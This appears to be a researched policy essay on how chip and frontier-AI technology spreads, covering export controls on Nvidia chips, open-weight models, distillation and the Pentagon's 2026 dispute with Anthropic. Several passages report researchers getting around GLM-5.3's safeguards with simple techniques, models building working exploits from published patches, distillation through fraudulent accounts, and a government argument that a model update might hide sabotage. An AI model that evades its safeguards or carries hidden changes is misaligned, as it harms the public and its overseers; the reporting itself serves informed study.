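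AT&T also had a legal reason to license its technology generously. The Justice Department had sued it in 1949 for abusing its market power, and high licence fees might have strengthened the government's case. The two sides settled in 1956 with a consent decree, a court order that both accept. AT&T restricted its business to telecommunications and licensed its semiconductor patents to any applicant for nominal fees, in return for access to the applicant's patents. Because AT&T could not sell transistors on the open market, it had little reason to stop others from making them. The decree therefore reinforced the policy of openness it had begun about five years earlier.

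The military required companies to share know-how. A missile programme could stall if the only maker of a chip had production problems or went out of business, so the armed forces demanded a second source, another American company able to make an identical part. The original maker had to hand over its designs and enough knowledge of its production process for the copy to match. Small companies often welcomed the rule, because customers were more likely to trust a new chip if a large manufacturer also made it. The military's bargaining power as the dominant buyer spread know-how faster than the sellers might have chosen to, at least within the United States.

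Know-how also spread when engineers changed jobs. William Shockley, one of the transistor's inventors, left Bell Labs and started a company near San Francisco. In 1957 eight of his staff left to found Fairchild's semiconductor business, and by 1968 Noyce and others had left Fairchild to start more companies, including Intel. These engineers risked at most a lawsuit, unlike nuclear engineers, who could go to prison for taking weapons designs to a new employer.

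The microprocessor, a whole computer processor on one chip, owed little to the military. Busicom, a Japanese calculator company, commissioned the first commercial one from Intel. Its contract initially gave it exclusive rights to the chip, without any secrecy law, but in 1971 Busicom let Intel sell the chip to others in return for a lower price.

### The Pentagon's restricted chip programme

By 1978 the government bought only 10 percent of integrated circuits, and manufacturers had little interest in its special requirements. Around 1980 the Pentagon therefore started the Very High Speed Integrated Circuit programme (VHSIC) to develop advanced chips for weapons. This time it restricted the results of the research it funded. Contracts limited publication, export rules covered production methods as well as chips, and officials could classify the technology. The Pentagon feared that early civilian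 sales would let Soviet engineers copy the chips.

Intel and Advanced Micro Devices refused to join the Pentagon's VHSIC programme, partly because of possible security restrictions. The companies that joined had invested about $300 million of their own money. They wanted to use the results in civilian products and keep them from rivals, whereas the Pentagon wanted to delay civilian use and share the results among defence contractors. IBM got around the sharing rules by combining VHSIC technology with technology of its own that the government could not make it disclose.

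The programme cost about $900 million, more than four times its original budget. In 1988 only one weapon, the F-111D aircraft, was receiving new circuit cards with the programme's chips. Meanwhile, Intel was about to release the 80486, a commercial processor with more than a million transistors.

The government was the intended customer in both the 1960s and the 1980s, but it restricted the technology much more in the 1980s, and some of the best companies stayed away. The market had also changed. In 1962 a chip maker had no civilian sales to lose by accepting military rules, but by 1980 those rules could shut it out of most of its market.

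### Japanese chips and American dependence

Chip technology reached Japan mainly through licences. The company that became Sony licensed the transistor from AT&T's manufacturing arm in the early 1950s and began selling transistor radios in 1955. With almost no military orders, Japanese firms concentrated on cheap germanium transistors for consumers, and by the end of the decade they were making about as many transistors as American firms.

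American companies sometimes gave up know-how to reach Japanese customers. Texas Instruments wanted to build a factory in Japan, but the Japanese government rejected the company's terms. In 1968 Texas Instruments accepted a joint venture with Sony and agreed to license its integrated circuit patents to Japanese manufacturers. A government that controls access to a large market can make such licences a condition of entry.

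From 1976 to 1980 the Japanese government and five electronics companies shared the cost of a research programme on more advanced chips. By the late 1980s Japanese firms sold about half of the world's chips and most of its memory chips.

The Pentagon worried about American chipmakers losing the civilian market. In 1987 the Defense Science Board, a panel of outside advisers, argued that American weapons depended on advanced electronics, which depended on companies that could make chips in large volumes. The board said only civilian demand could support such volumes, so if American companies lost that market, the armed forces would come to depend on foreign suppliers.

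The government and 14 companies then set up a research consortium, Sematech, to improve American production methods. The Cato Institute described a proposal in Congress to give it $500 million over five years. The industry's trade association had put forward the idea before the Defense Science Board did. Sematech's members had planned to share sensitive production know-how but never did, because they were competitors. The consortium instead helped chip makers work with their equipment suppliers. American firms recovered in the 1990s, but Mowery attributes much of the improvement to the decline of Japanese manufacturers and to new customers for American equipment in South Korea and Taiwan.

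A 1986 trade agreement with Japan was meant to stop Japanese firms selling chips below cost. Slomovic blames it for a shortage of memory chips that hurt American computer makers and helped South Korean companies enter the market. The American chip industry replied that cheap Japanese imports had already caused the shortage by driving American firms out of the business.

### Export controls on AI chips

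The United States has since tried to stop China from buying a commercial chip that was already on sale. Nvidia, a Californian company, developed its processors for video games, and they turned out to suit AI because they do many simple calculations at once. The US government did not fund most of this development and was not an important customer. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes Nvidia's most advanced chips, but American rules also cover foreign-made chips that rely on American technology.

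On 7 October 2022 the Commerce Department required licences to export the most powerful AI chips to China, and said it would usually refuse them. It also restricted equipment for making advanced chips. The department measured a chip by multiplying the number of operations it can do per second, in trillions, by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. Nvidia's A100 could do 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers:

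312 × 16 = 4,992

The limit of 4,800 applied only to chips that could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800, which calculated as fast as the A100 but exchanged data at 400 gigabytes per second. In October 2023 the department dropped the data-exchange condition, which brought the A800 under the ban. Nvidia then designed the H20, which had much less computing power but fast memory, useful for running trained AI models.

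| Chip | Score | Treatment of sales to China |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | Restricted from 2022 |
| A800 | 4,992 | Allowed until October 2023 |
| H20 | 2,368 | Licence required from April 2025; approvals promised that July |
| H200 | About 15,800 | Case-by-case review from January 2026 |
| B200 | About 36,000 | Above the January 2026 limit |

Each new version shows that Nvidia wanted to sell to China. It could have obeyed the rules by stopping at the first ban, but it repeatedly designed the best product the law still allowed.

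### Lobbying, reversals and export fees

In its last days in January 2025, the Biden administration announced a wider system of licences and limits that would have covered most countries. Nvidia attacked it publicly, and the Trump administration cancelled it in May, before companies had to comply.

In April 2025 the Trump administration tightened its export rules for China by telling Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 chip there. Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion, mostly for unsold stock and purchase commitments, and said it had been unable to ship another $2.5 billion worth of H20s that quarter. China had accounted for $17 billion, or 13 percent, of Nvidia's revenue in the fiscal year that ended in January 2025.

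Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, met President Trump in July, and within days the company announced that the government had promised to grant licences for the H20. In August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15 percent of its revenue from H20 sales. In December Trump said that Nvidia could also sell the H200, which has more than six times the H20's computing power, if the government received 25 percent.

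These payments resemble the recoupment charge *r* in the export model, except that the government had no development costs to recover. They do not reduce the security cost S, so critics of the decision objected that Washington was giving up a security restriction for money.

The Commerce Department put the H200 policy into a formal rule in January 2026. The rule replaced near-automatic refusal with case-by-case review for chips that scored below 21,000 on a measure of processing performance and stayed under a limit on memory speed. An independent laboratory in the United States had to test the chips before export, and the quantity shipped to China could not exceed half the quantity sold to American customers. The seller also had to show that the exports would not cause shortages in the United States. A separate order imposed a 25 percent tariff on chips that entered the United States on their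 way to other countries. Taxing the chips as imports avoided the Constitution's ban on taxing exports.

Congress was less willing to loosen the controls. Some members wanted to make chip companies offer their products to American customers before selling them to China. Nvidia lobbied against the proposal, and Congress left it out of the annual defence act in December 2025.

### Smuggling and Chinese substitutes

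AI chips are small, valuable and widely sold, so buyers can obtain them through middlemen in countries without a ban. In December 2025 the Justice Department described a smuggling network that had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips, some with false labels. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute, estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips to China in 2024. Chinese companies can also use the chips without importing them, by renting computing power from data centres abroad.

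The main Chinese substitute is Huawei's Ascend series. In 2025 Huawei introduced a system that links 384 of these chips and has about 1.7 times the computing power of a leading Nvidia system with 72 chips. Each Huawei chip therefore has about a third of the computing power of an Nvidia chip. The Huawei system also uses roughly four times as much electricity as the Nvidia one. China has plenty of electricity, but the restrictions on equipment make it harder for its factories to produce enough advanced chips. Huawei also obtained many early chips from TSMC through an intermediary, despite American rules.

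### Whether the controls are worthwhile

Supporters of the controls argue that computing power limits how many advanced AI systems China can train and run, including military ones. Chips are easier to restrict than AI software because they are physical objects and only a few companies can make the best ones. In their view, the controls can work despite some smuggling: if smugglers supply a tenth of what Chinese companies would have bought openly, the controls still block most of the computing power.

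Huang called the controls a failure in May 2025. He argued that Nvidia's sales to China pay for research in the United States and keep Chinese programmers dependent on Nvidia's software, while a ban gives Huawei a protected market. The argument about research is weak so far, because Nvidia's total revenue more than doubled in the fiscal year that ended in January 2025, and other customers wanted more of its advanced chips than it could supply. A smaller company with fewer customers elsewhere might not have recovered its investment.

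His point about substitutes is stronger, but it is hard to know how much of China's effort the controls caused. The Chinese government had made self-sufficiency in chips an official goal by 2015, seven years before the ban. The controls gave private Chinese companies a reason to pursue that goal too, since they could no longer rely on American suppliers.

China's reaction to the looser rules suggests that it values self-sufficiency more than immediate access. In 2025 Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying the H20 and reportedly told large technology firms to stop ordering another Nvidia chip designed for China. In January 2026 they reportedly told customs agents to keep the H200 out of the country. Nvidia said the following month that Washington had approved small quantities of the H200 but it had not yet earned any revenue from them. The customers' own government was obstructing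 sales that Nvidia wanted to make and Washington had partly allowed, a possibility that the export model leaves out.

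## Frontier AI: many customers and fast-spreading capabilities

Companies buy Nvidia's best chips mainly to train and run frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time. The leading AI developers found civilian customers before the Pentagon came to them, whereas the first chip makers needed military orders before civilians would buy from them.

### Who pays for frontier AI

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026 (Nolan, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, 2026). OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, took in $10 billion, almost three times as much as a year earlier (The Straits Times, *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion*, 2026). The investment research firm PitchBook (2026) estimated in June that businesses provided 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue and that more than 1,000 of them paid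 over $1 million a year.

Defence provides very little of frontier AI companies' revenue. In mid-2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Paid in full in a single quarter, that would equal about 1 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 and 2 percent of OpenAI's. The armed forces also buy AI through contractors such as Palantir, so the true share may be higher, and Brookings' *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?* (2026) reports significant growth in federal AI contracts. But Anthropic's revenue kept rising after the Pentagon blacklisted it in early 2026, which a maker of fighter aircraft could not expect in the same position.

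Private investors fund much of frontier AI development. In November 2026 OpenAI was raising funds at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) mentions Google's plan to raise $80 billion for AI infrastructure. That is about two and a half times what the US government spent developing the F-22, before adjusting for inflation.

In the export model, a firm with civilian customers has to sell widely to recover its investment *K*, and for frontier AI companies *K* is very large. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic has committed to spending $895.4 billion on computing power. That is about 13 years of revenue at its third-quarter rate. OpenAI has cut its prices to win customers, yet *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports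 that its sales were no higher at the end of November than two months earlier. Neither company could afford to reserve its products for a few buyers for long.

### Paid access

A language model consists largely of numbers called weights, which the developer's computers adjust during training until the model gives useful answers. Most American developers keep the weights of their best models on computers they control. A customer sends a question through an app, or a program sends it automatically, and those computers return an answer. *AI and International Security*, a paper from OpenAI (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), puts the number of users of large AI models at roughly one person in ten worldwide.

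Paid access spreads the use of a model very fast but spreads hardly any of the know-how behind it, because customers see neither the weights nor the training method. The developer can watch for misuse, refuse requests and close accounts. It can cut off a foreign customer's access immediately, whereas an exporter of fighters can only withhold spare parts and wait for the aircraft to become useless.

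In June 2026, shortly after Anthropic released a model called Claude Fable 5, the US government abruptly barred the company from giving foreign nationals access to it and a related model, Mythos 5 (Fortune, 2026). Officials feared that users could get around the safeguards limiting Fable 5's use for tasks such as finding software flaws. The order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). The company switched both models off for everyone. It described the problem as narrow and said the government had not sent it detailed written evidence.

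On 26 June the Commerce Department cleared Mythos 5 for "certain trusted partners", and four days later Fortune reported that Anthropic was restoring Fable 5 worldwide. The legal news service Mondaq called the order the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model. The US government had also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

Like Lockheed with the F-22, Anthropic was willing to sell Fable 5 abroad, but the government forbade it. The government had not paid for Fable 5 and was not an important customer for it, but could still stop the sales as a regulator. Having many customers did not protect Anthropic, although it may have made the government relent sooner.

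### Open weights

Some developers publish their models' weights, so anyone can download a model, run it and train it further. The research firm SemiAnalysis describes Meta's Llama 2, released in 2023, as the first open-weight model to approach the frontier. By late 2026, the best open-weight models came from China.

A developer that publishes a model's weights cannot recall the model. It also cannot enforce safeguards on downloaded copies, as The Next Web points out in *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. The Next Web describes a test in which GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, refused none of the tasks involving cyberattacks or dangerous biology.

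Running a large model still takes expensive hardware. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, has 2.8 trillion parameters, or weights. At half a byte each, they would fill 1.4 terabytes, roughly the memory of ten Nvidia H200 chips. An army could easily afford that, but few individuals could. However, *Open-weight models*, from the research group Epoch AI, reports that models small enough to run on a home computer's graphics chip match the frontier models of a year or less earlier.

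Open weights also spread some know-how. Engineers can study how a model is structured and adapt the model to their own purposes, such as analysing intercepted messages in a particular language. But the weights do not come with the training data or a record of failed experiments, so a country does not learn how to build Kimi's successor just by downloading Kimi.

Moonshot began selling access to Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October 2026 and gave away the weights on 4 November. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, notes that it charged the same as OpenAI did for GPT-6.1 Sol and half as much as Anthropic did for Claude Opus 5.5. A company trying to catch up may gain more in users and reputation than it loses to people who run their own copies. AT&T made a similar calculation when it taught other companies to make transistors.

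### Publication and staff movement

In the early years of language models, know-how spread mainly through publication. In 2017 eight researchers at Google published the transformer, the design behind almost all current language models, and competitors built their own from the paper. OpenAI broke with this custom in March 2023, when it left the model's size, training data and training method out of its report on GPT-4, citing competition as one reason. In 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind was holding back strategically important papers for six months. The average score on Stanford University's Foundation Model Transparency Index, which measures how much developers disclose, fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, although Stanford also changed some of the questions.

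No government ordered this secrecy. The companies wanted to sell their models and hide how they made them, as Urenco did with its centrifuges.

Hiding the method does not always delay competitors for long. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, a model that reasons at length before it answers, and concealed most of that reasoning from users. The Chinese company DeepSeek matched it 130 days later with its open-weight model R1, according to Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). Competitors already knew from OpenAI's announcement that the approach worked, much as readers of the Smyth Report learned which methods of making bomb material worked. DeepSeek then published its own training method, which gave everyone access to know-how that OpenAI had kept private.

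Even published papers leave out a lot, such as how to keep thousands of chips working together for months. People who change jobs take this tacit knowledge with them. All eight inventors of the transformer eventually left Google, several to start companies, and former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. Such moves are easier in California because its courts do not enforce most agreements that forbid employees to join a competitor. In 2025 Meta reportedly offered some researchers more than $100 million to join.

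Personal contact spreads know-how less easily across borders than within them. American export rules treat showing controlled technology to a foreign national as an export, even inside the United States. In 2025, Chinese officials reportedly advised leading AI researchers to avoid travelling to the United States.

### Distillation

Distillation means training one AI model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher, so that the student acquires some of the teacher's abilities. The copier sends the teacher a large number of questions and saves its answers. The student then learns to predict each answer word by word. For an answer with the words *y*₁ to *yₙ*, training tries to reduce the loss

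L = −[ln *q*(*y*₁) + ln *q*(*y*₂) + … + ln *q*(*yₙ*)]

where *q* is the probability that the student assigned to each word, given the question and the words before it. If the student gave the teacher's next word a probability of 0.2, that word adds 1.61 to the loss. Once training has raised the probability to 0.8, the same word adds only 0.22.

The answers are cheap to collect. AI companies charge by the token, which is a word or part of a word. GPT-6.1 Sol costs $10 per million output tokens, so a million answers of 2,000 tokens each would cost $20,000.

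Distillation trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. A copier that only rents access to the teacher can thus get a model of its own, which it can run without the teacher's developer. The copier obtains the results of the teacher's training but not the method, and it needs a capable student and plenty of computing power to make use of them. To keep up, it also needs new teachers as more advanced models appear.

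In February 2026 Anthropic accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. The Chinese commentator She Zongming writes in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* (2026) that American security agencies then took up the issue, OpenAI published its first report on countering distillation, and Anthropic strengthened its defences.

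Moonshot denied that Kimi K3 was a copy and credited its own changes to the model's design. She Zongming adds that Kimi K3.1 Pro improved even after the new defences were in place, which is a fair answer to the most extreme accusation, that Chinese models depend entirely on distillation. But Moonshot could have collected answers before then or found a way around the defences, and nobody outside the company can tell how much distillation contributed.

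Company and government interests align more closely on distillation than on chip smuggling. Nvidia has already been paid for a chip that a smuggler resells in China, but an AI developer may lose customers to a student model trained on the outputs of the developer's model.

### How far behind open-weight models are

In early December 2026 the best open-weight model was about three months behind the best public closed models, whose developers keep the weights to themselves. That is Raschka's figure. He used an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis that scores models from different years on a common scale. For each open-weight model, he looked for the first day on which a publicly available closed model had scored at least as high:

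lag = today's date − date when a closed model first reached the same score

Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, a level that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached by 1 September. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot released Kimi's weights on 4 November and 93 days on 3 December, although Kimi had not changed. Measured this way, the lag grows by a day every day until somebody releases a better open-weight model, and then it drops suddenly.

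Epoch AI found a longer lag in cybersecurity, of six to seven months. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, measured it with a version of Epoch's index that covers only cybersecurity tests. Mantell and Stewart (2026) give the underlying scores in *The Epoch Brief*. In October the top open-weight model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, scored 160, which put it between two closed OpenAI models, GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). Mantell and Stewart warn that some of the scores come from only a few tests.

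Epoch AI published this estimate before the release of Kimi's weights. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has since tested Kimi on simulated computer networks. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compares it with a closed model from June, which suggests a lag of about five months when the weights came out. AISI concluded that the gap had broadly held since July. AISI's earlier study, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, had found that the gap was shrinking, after being 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

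| Source | Subject | Date | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General ability | December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |
| Raschka | General ability | December 2026 | Amazon's Ergo, the best American one | 177 days |
| Epoch AI | General ability | January to May 2026 | The best at each point | 4 months on average |
| Epoch AI | Cybersecurity | October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
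| AISI | Cybersecurity | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4–7 months |

The measured lag can depend as much on the choice of test as on the subject. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 tests, found that open models lagged by four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private ones. Developers can train their models on public questions, deliberately or not, so the longer figure may be more accurate.

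Neither Raschka nor Epoch AI measured the gap to the best models that exist, because companies finish and use a model before they release it. Anthropic and OpenAI, for example, found cryptographic weaknesses with unreleased models. Raschka acknowledges that companies may have reached these scores earlier in private. If Anthropic had finished Fable 5.1 two months before its release, the lag in December would have been five months instead of three. But Chinese companies also have models before they publish the weights. Moonshot was selling access to Kimi K3.1 Pro 52 days after Fable 5.1 had reached the same level, so the company was closer to its American competitors than the 64-day lag at the release of its weights suggests.

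All these lags are short compared with the 18 years between the first quiet American submarine and the Soviet Victor III. Having many customers explains only part of this speed. Weights also cost almost nothing to copy, while every stealth fighter needs a factory and skilled workers. A model that a government built only for itself would spread just as fast if somebody leaked the weights.

### What companies hold back

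In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find software flaws and build complete attacks to exploit them. It gave the model only to selected organisations, under a programme called Project Glasswing. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) explains that Anthropic expected other models to gain this ability and wanted defenders to have a head start. Project Glasswing's participants found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software.

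The export model does not allow for such a decision, because in it a firm sells whatever is profitable and leaves the security cost S to the government. Anthropic took that cost into account itself. It may have cared about the harm, feared the blame for an attack or wanted a reputation for caution, and its actions do not show which mattered most. The wait for a public model was short, as Anthropic released Fable 5 with safeguards in June.

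Other developers soon reduced the value of this restraint. By late September, Fasano and colleagues judged that GLM-5.3 was also strong at building complete attacks, and they got around its safeguards 64 to 100 percent of the time using simple techniques. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, GLM-5.3's developer, but Epoch AI scored the model only 5 points below Mythos Preview, which supports the comparison. Uren (2026) had argued in June that open-weight models made the debate about access to Mythos irrelevant.

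A head start of about five months helps only if defenders repair flaws quickly, and a repair can reveal the flaw to attackers. Epoch AI gave GLM-5.3 security fixes for Firefox that the developers had published but not yet sent to users. The model identified what the fixes were for and built working attacks on six versions of the browser, for about $1,000 each.

Moonshot also held back some capability by removing cyberattack material from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro before it released the weights. The Next Web reported in October that this had cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 percent. The previous model had scored 33 percent, so the released model was still much better at hacking.

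Alibaba, another Chinese developer known for open-weight models, launched Qwen4-Max in November without releasing the weights, according to Bloomberg. Alibaba had also kept earlier Max models closed. A company can use open weights to attract users and still charge for its best product.

A large customer base can even help a company build know-how that others lack. *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), from the AI research newsletter Interconnects, suggests that closed developers could gain a lasting technical advantage by training directly on user feedback, which competitors cannot download. More customers would then widen access while making the know-how harder to match.

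### Export promotion and China's draft controls

The US government both promotes and restricts AI exports. In July 2025 President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to set up a programme to promote packages of American AI technology abroad, including chips, models and applications. The aim was for other countries to rely on American technology rather than technology from US rivals. His AI Action Plan, published the same month, also encouraged American companies to release open-weight models. Less than a year later, the government barred all foreign nationals from using Fable 5.

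The two policies are consistent if officials expect most exports to increase American influence and a few to do serious harm. The government sells the F-35 and withholds the F-22 for similar reasons. But it decided against exporting the F-22 before production began, and it restricted Fable 5 after customers were using it.

On 16 October 2026 China's commerce ministry proposed its own restrictions on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, AI agents and computing clusters. According to AsiaOne, the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas but not access through websites, apps or programming interfaces. It exempts technology that is already public through papers or open-source releases, and it would simplify licensing for future open-source exports. The ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one purpose was to prevent misuse.

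The draft treats access and know-how differently. A Chinese company could still let foreign customers query its model, but it might need a licence to install the model on their computers, where they could study or copy it. The American order of June instead cut off access to models whose weights Anthropic had never offered to anyone.

If China adopts the controls and applies them strictly, open-weight models could lag further behind, because the best ones are Chinese. Companies such as Moonshot would be forbidden to release models they had been willing to give away. The simplified licensing suggests that Beijing doesn't intend to block such releases, though the controls would give it the power to do so.

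### From access to military use

Armed forces may gain little from a model even if they can easily obtain it. OpenAI's Pruet and colleagues interviewed senior national security officials, who often called adoption the decisive factor. Richard Danzig, a former US navy secretary, compared the problem to a feast set before someone whose "jaw is wired shut".

Military organisations often lack the conditions that make AI useful in business. *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (Lindsay, 2023) argues that commercial AI benefits from plentiful data and from stable institutions that make clear what counts as a good result. An online shop can check millions of predictions against its sales, but wars are rare, each differs from the last, and the enemy tries to corrupt the data. Commanders may also disagree about what they want to achieve.

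*Engines of Power* (Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe, 2023) argues from the history of electricity that technologies with very wide uses change armed forces broadly but slowly, often through gains in the civilian economy. In Ding and Dafoe's view, the advantage goes to armed forces that can draw on a strong civilian industry. If they are right, a country that downloads a good model but has few engineers and data centres will gain much less from it than the lag in test scores implies.

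The American armed forces are a useful test because they have had access to some of the best models. Their Maven targeting system, which Palantir supplies, originally relied on older AI that recognises objects in images. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026) quotes an official's estimate that this older AI raised the number of targets the military could process each day from fewer than 100 to 1,000, and that adding Claude raised it to 5,000.

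During the first 38 days of the 2026 war with Iran, American forces struck more than 13,000 targets, or about 340 a day. Processing a target is not the same as striking it, but the gap between the two rates suggests that the campaign was limited by something other than AI, such as the supply of aircraft and munitions. Steckler, a former army aviation officer, judges that the faster strikes neither brought strategic success nor changed how the United States fights.

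He groups the obstacles to adoption into eight categories, from technical problems and military culture to testing and oversight. As an example of slow change, he says the army took twelve years to replace its fitness test. He expects that a total war against an equally powerful enemy would reduce most of these obstacles. Even then, the United States could not quickly replace the Chinese components in its drones or retrain its forces to use them.

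Some of these obstacles apply less to software than to machines. An intelligence analyst can use a language model in an office with a good connection to a data centre, but a small drone has to carry its own computer and battery. The best object-recognition models that run on such devices perform about 30 percent worse than their laboratory versions. Both sides in Ukraine use millions of drones, but human pilots still control most of them. Some drones trail a fibre-optic cable so that the enemy cannot jam the connection.

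Computing power also limits how much armed forces can use AI. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72 percent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China, where American chip controls restrict imports. Two armed forces with equally good models could therefore differ greatly in how many documents, images or battle plans they can analyse in a day.

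### Which of Horowitz's scenarios fits

Horowitz expected military AI to spread quickly if it resembled civilian AI, and slowly if its most important uses had no civilian counterpart. The evidence suggests fast spread in intelligence analysis, planning, logistics and software development. The Pentagon added a commercial model to Maven instead of paying to develop a new one, and other countries can download models that match the best public models of a few months earlier.

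Cyber operations also fit the fast scenario. A model that finds software flaws for programmers to repair can find the same flaws for an attacker. Companies and governments have restricted such models more than others, but the measured lag of public models is still only months.

Drones that must fight without a connection to a pilot and software that coordinates a whole battle at machine speed are more likely to spread slowly. They need combat data, protection against jamming and extensive testing with real forces, and few civilian customers would pay for that work. Civilian research on self-driving cars and image recognition contributes to such systems but leaves much of the work to the military. The evidence here is weaker because no country is known to have fielded such battle-coordination software, so nobody can measure how fast it spreads.

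Horowitz also thought that only rich states could follow if training military systems required enormous computing power. Training civilian frontier models now requires it. Many countries can use these models, but the companies that train the best ones are concentrated in the United States and China.

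## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for every lawful purpose, and the government tried to bar the company from all federal work. The dispute was about how the American armed forces may use AI rather than who abroad may have it, but it is still a good test of how much a government can demand from a supplier with many other customers.

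### From a contract to a deadline

American intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, describes what followed, mostly from undisputed evidence. The Pentagon vetted Anthropic for 18 months before clearing it to support top-secret projects. From March 2025 it used Claude Gov, a version for national security users. That July its AI office signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic, one of its four contracts with AI developers worth up to $200 million each.

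Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon were looser than those for ordinary customers. They allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, for example, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack without a human decision. Anthropic had no technical way to enforce these limits. Claude Gov's monitoring software could score requests for risk but not block them, and the company could not see the requests or the scores.

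In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept a clause permitting "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every AI contract.

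Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but said that many other suppliers had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it did not, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners and other agencies. He might instead use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government direct private production for national defence, to make Anthropic provide Claude without the restrictions.

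Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. He accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, but said some uses were "simply outside the bounds of what today's technology can safely and reliably do". He had already offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

About an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced the designation and barred any company that did business with the military from conducting "any commercial activity with Anthropic". He signed the formal determination on 3 March.

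### Two lawsuits

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the Pentagon had relied on two laws, as Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) explains. One of them, Section 3252, defines a supply chain risk as the danger that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a national security system. Congress passed it in 2010 out of concern about foreign components.

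On 26 March, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco blocked the government's actions under that law. On 8 April, the appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the second designation, made under the other law. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering in how the Pentagon obtained vital AI during a war.

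In her final ruling on 27 August, Lin found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism and had given it no chance to respond first. By then the government had abandoned its main technical argument, that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during an operation. Anthropic can cut off a commercial customer at once, but it had no access to copies installed on Pentagon systems. Government lawyers still argued that a future version might contain hidden changes. Lin replied that the Pentagon tested each new version before using it, and that nobody had given a reason to think Anthropic planned sabotage.

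On 25 September the Washington court upheld the second designation by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas, who wrote that the Pentagon "had ample support" for treating Claude as a national security risk. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented over whether the law's definition of a supply chain risk covered Anthropic.

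| Government action in 2026 | What it restricted | Result in court |
|---|---|---|
| Trump's order, 27 February | Use of Claude by all federal agencies | Unlawful (August) |
| Hegseth's announcement, 27 February | All business between Anthropic and military contractors | Unlawful (August) |
| Designation under Section 3252, 3 March | Anthropic's products in national security systems | Unlawful (August) |
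| Designation under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, 3 March | Claude in the Pentagon's supply chain, including contractors' work for it | Upheld (September) |

Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case, which was still open in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree, because in three major cases since 2018 it has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive.

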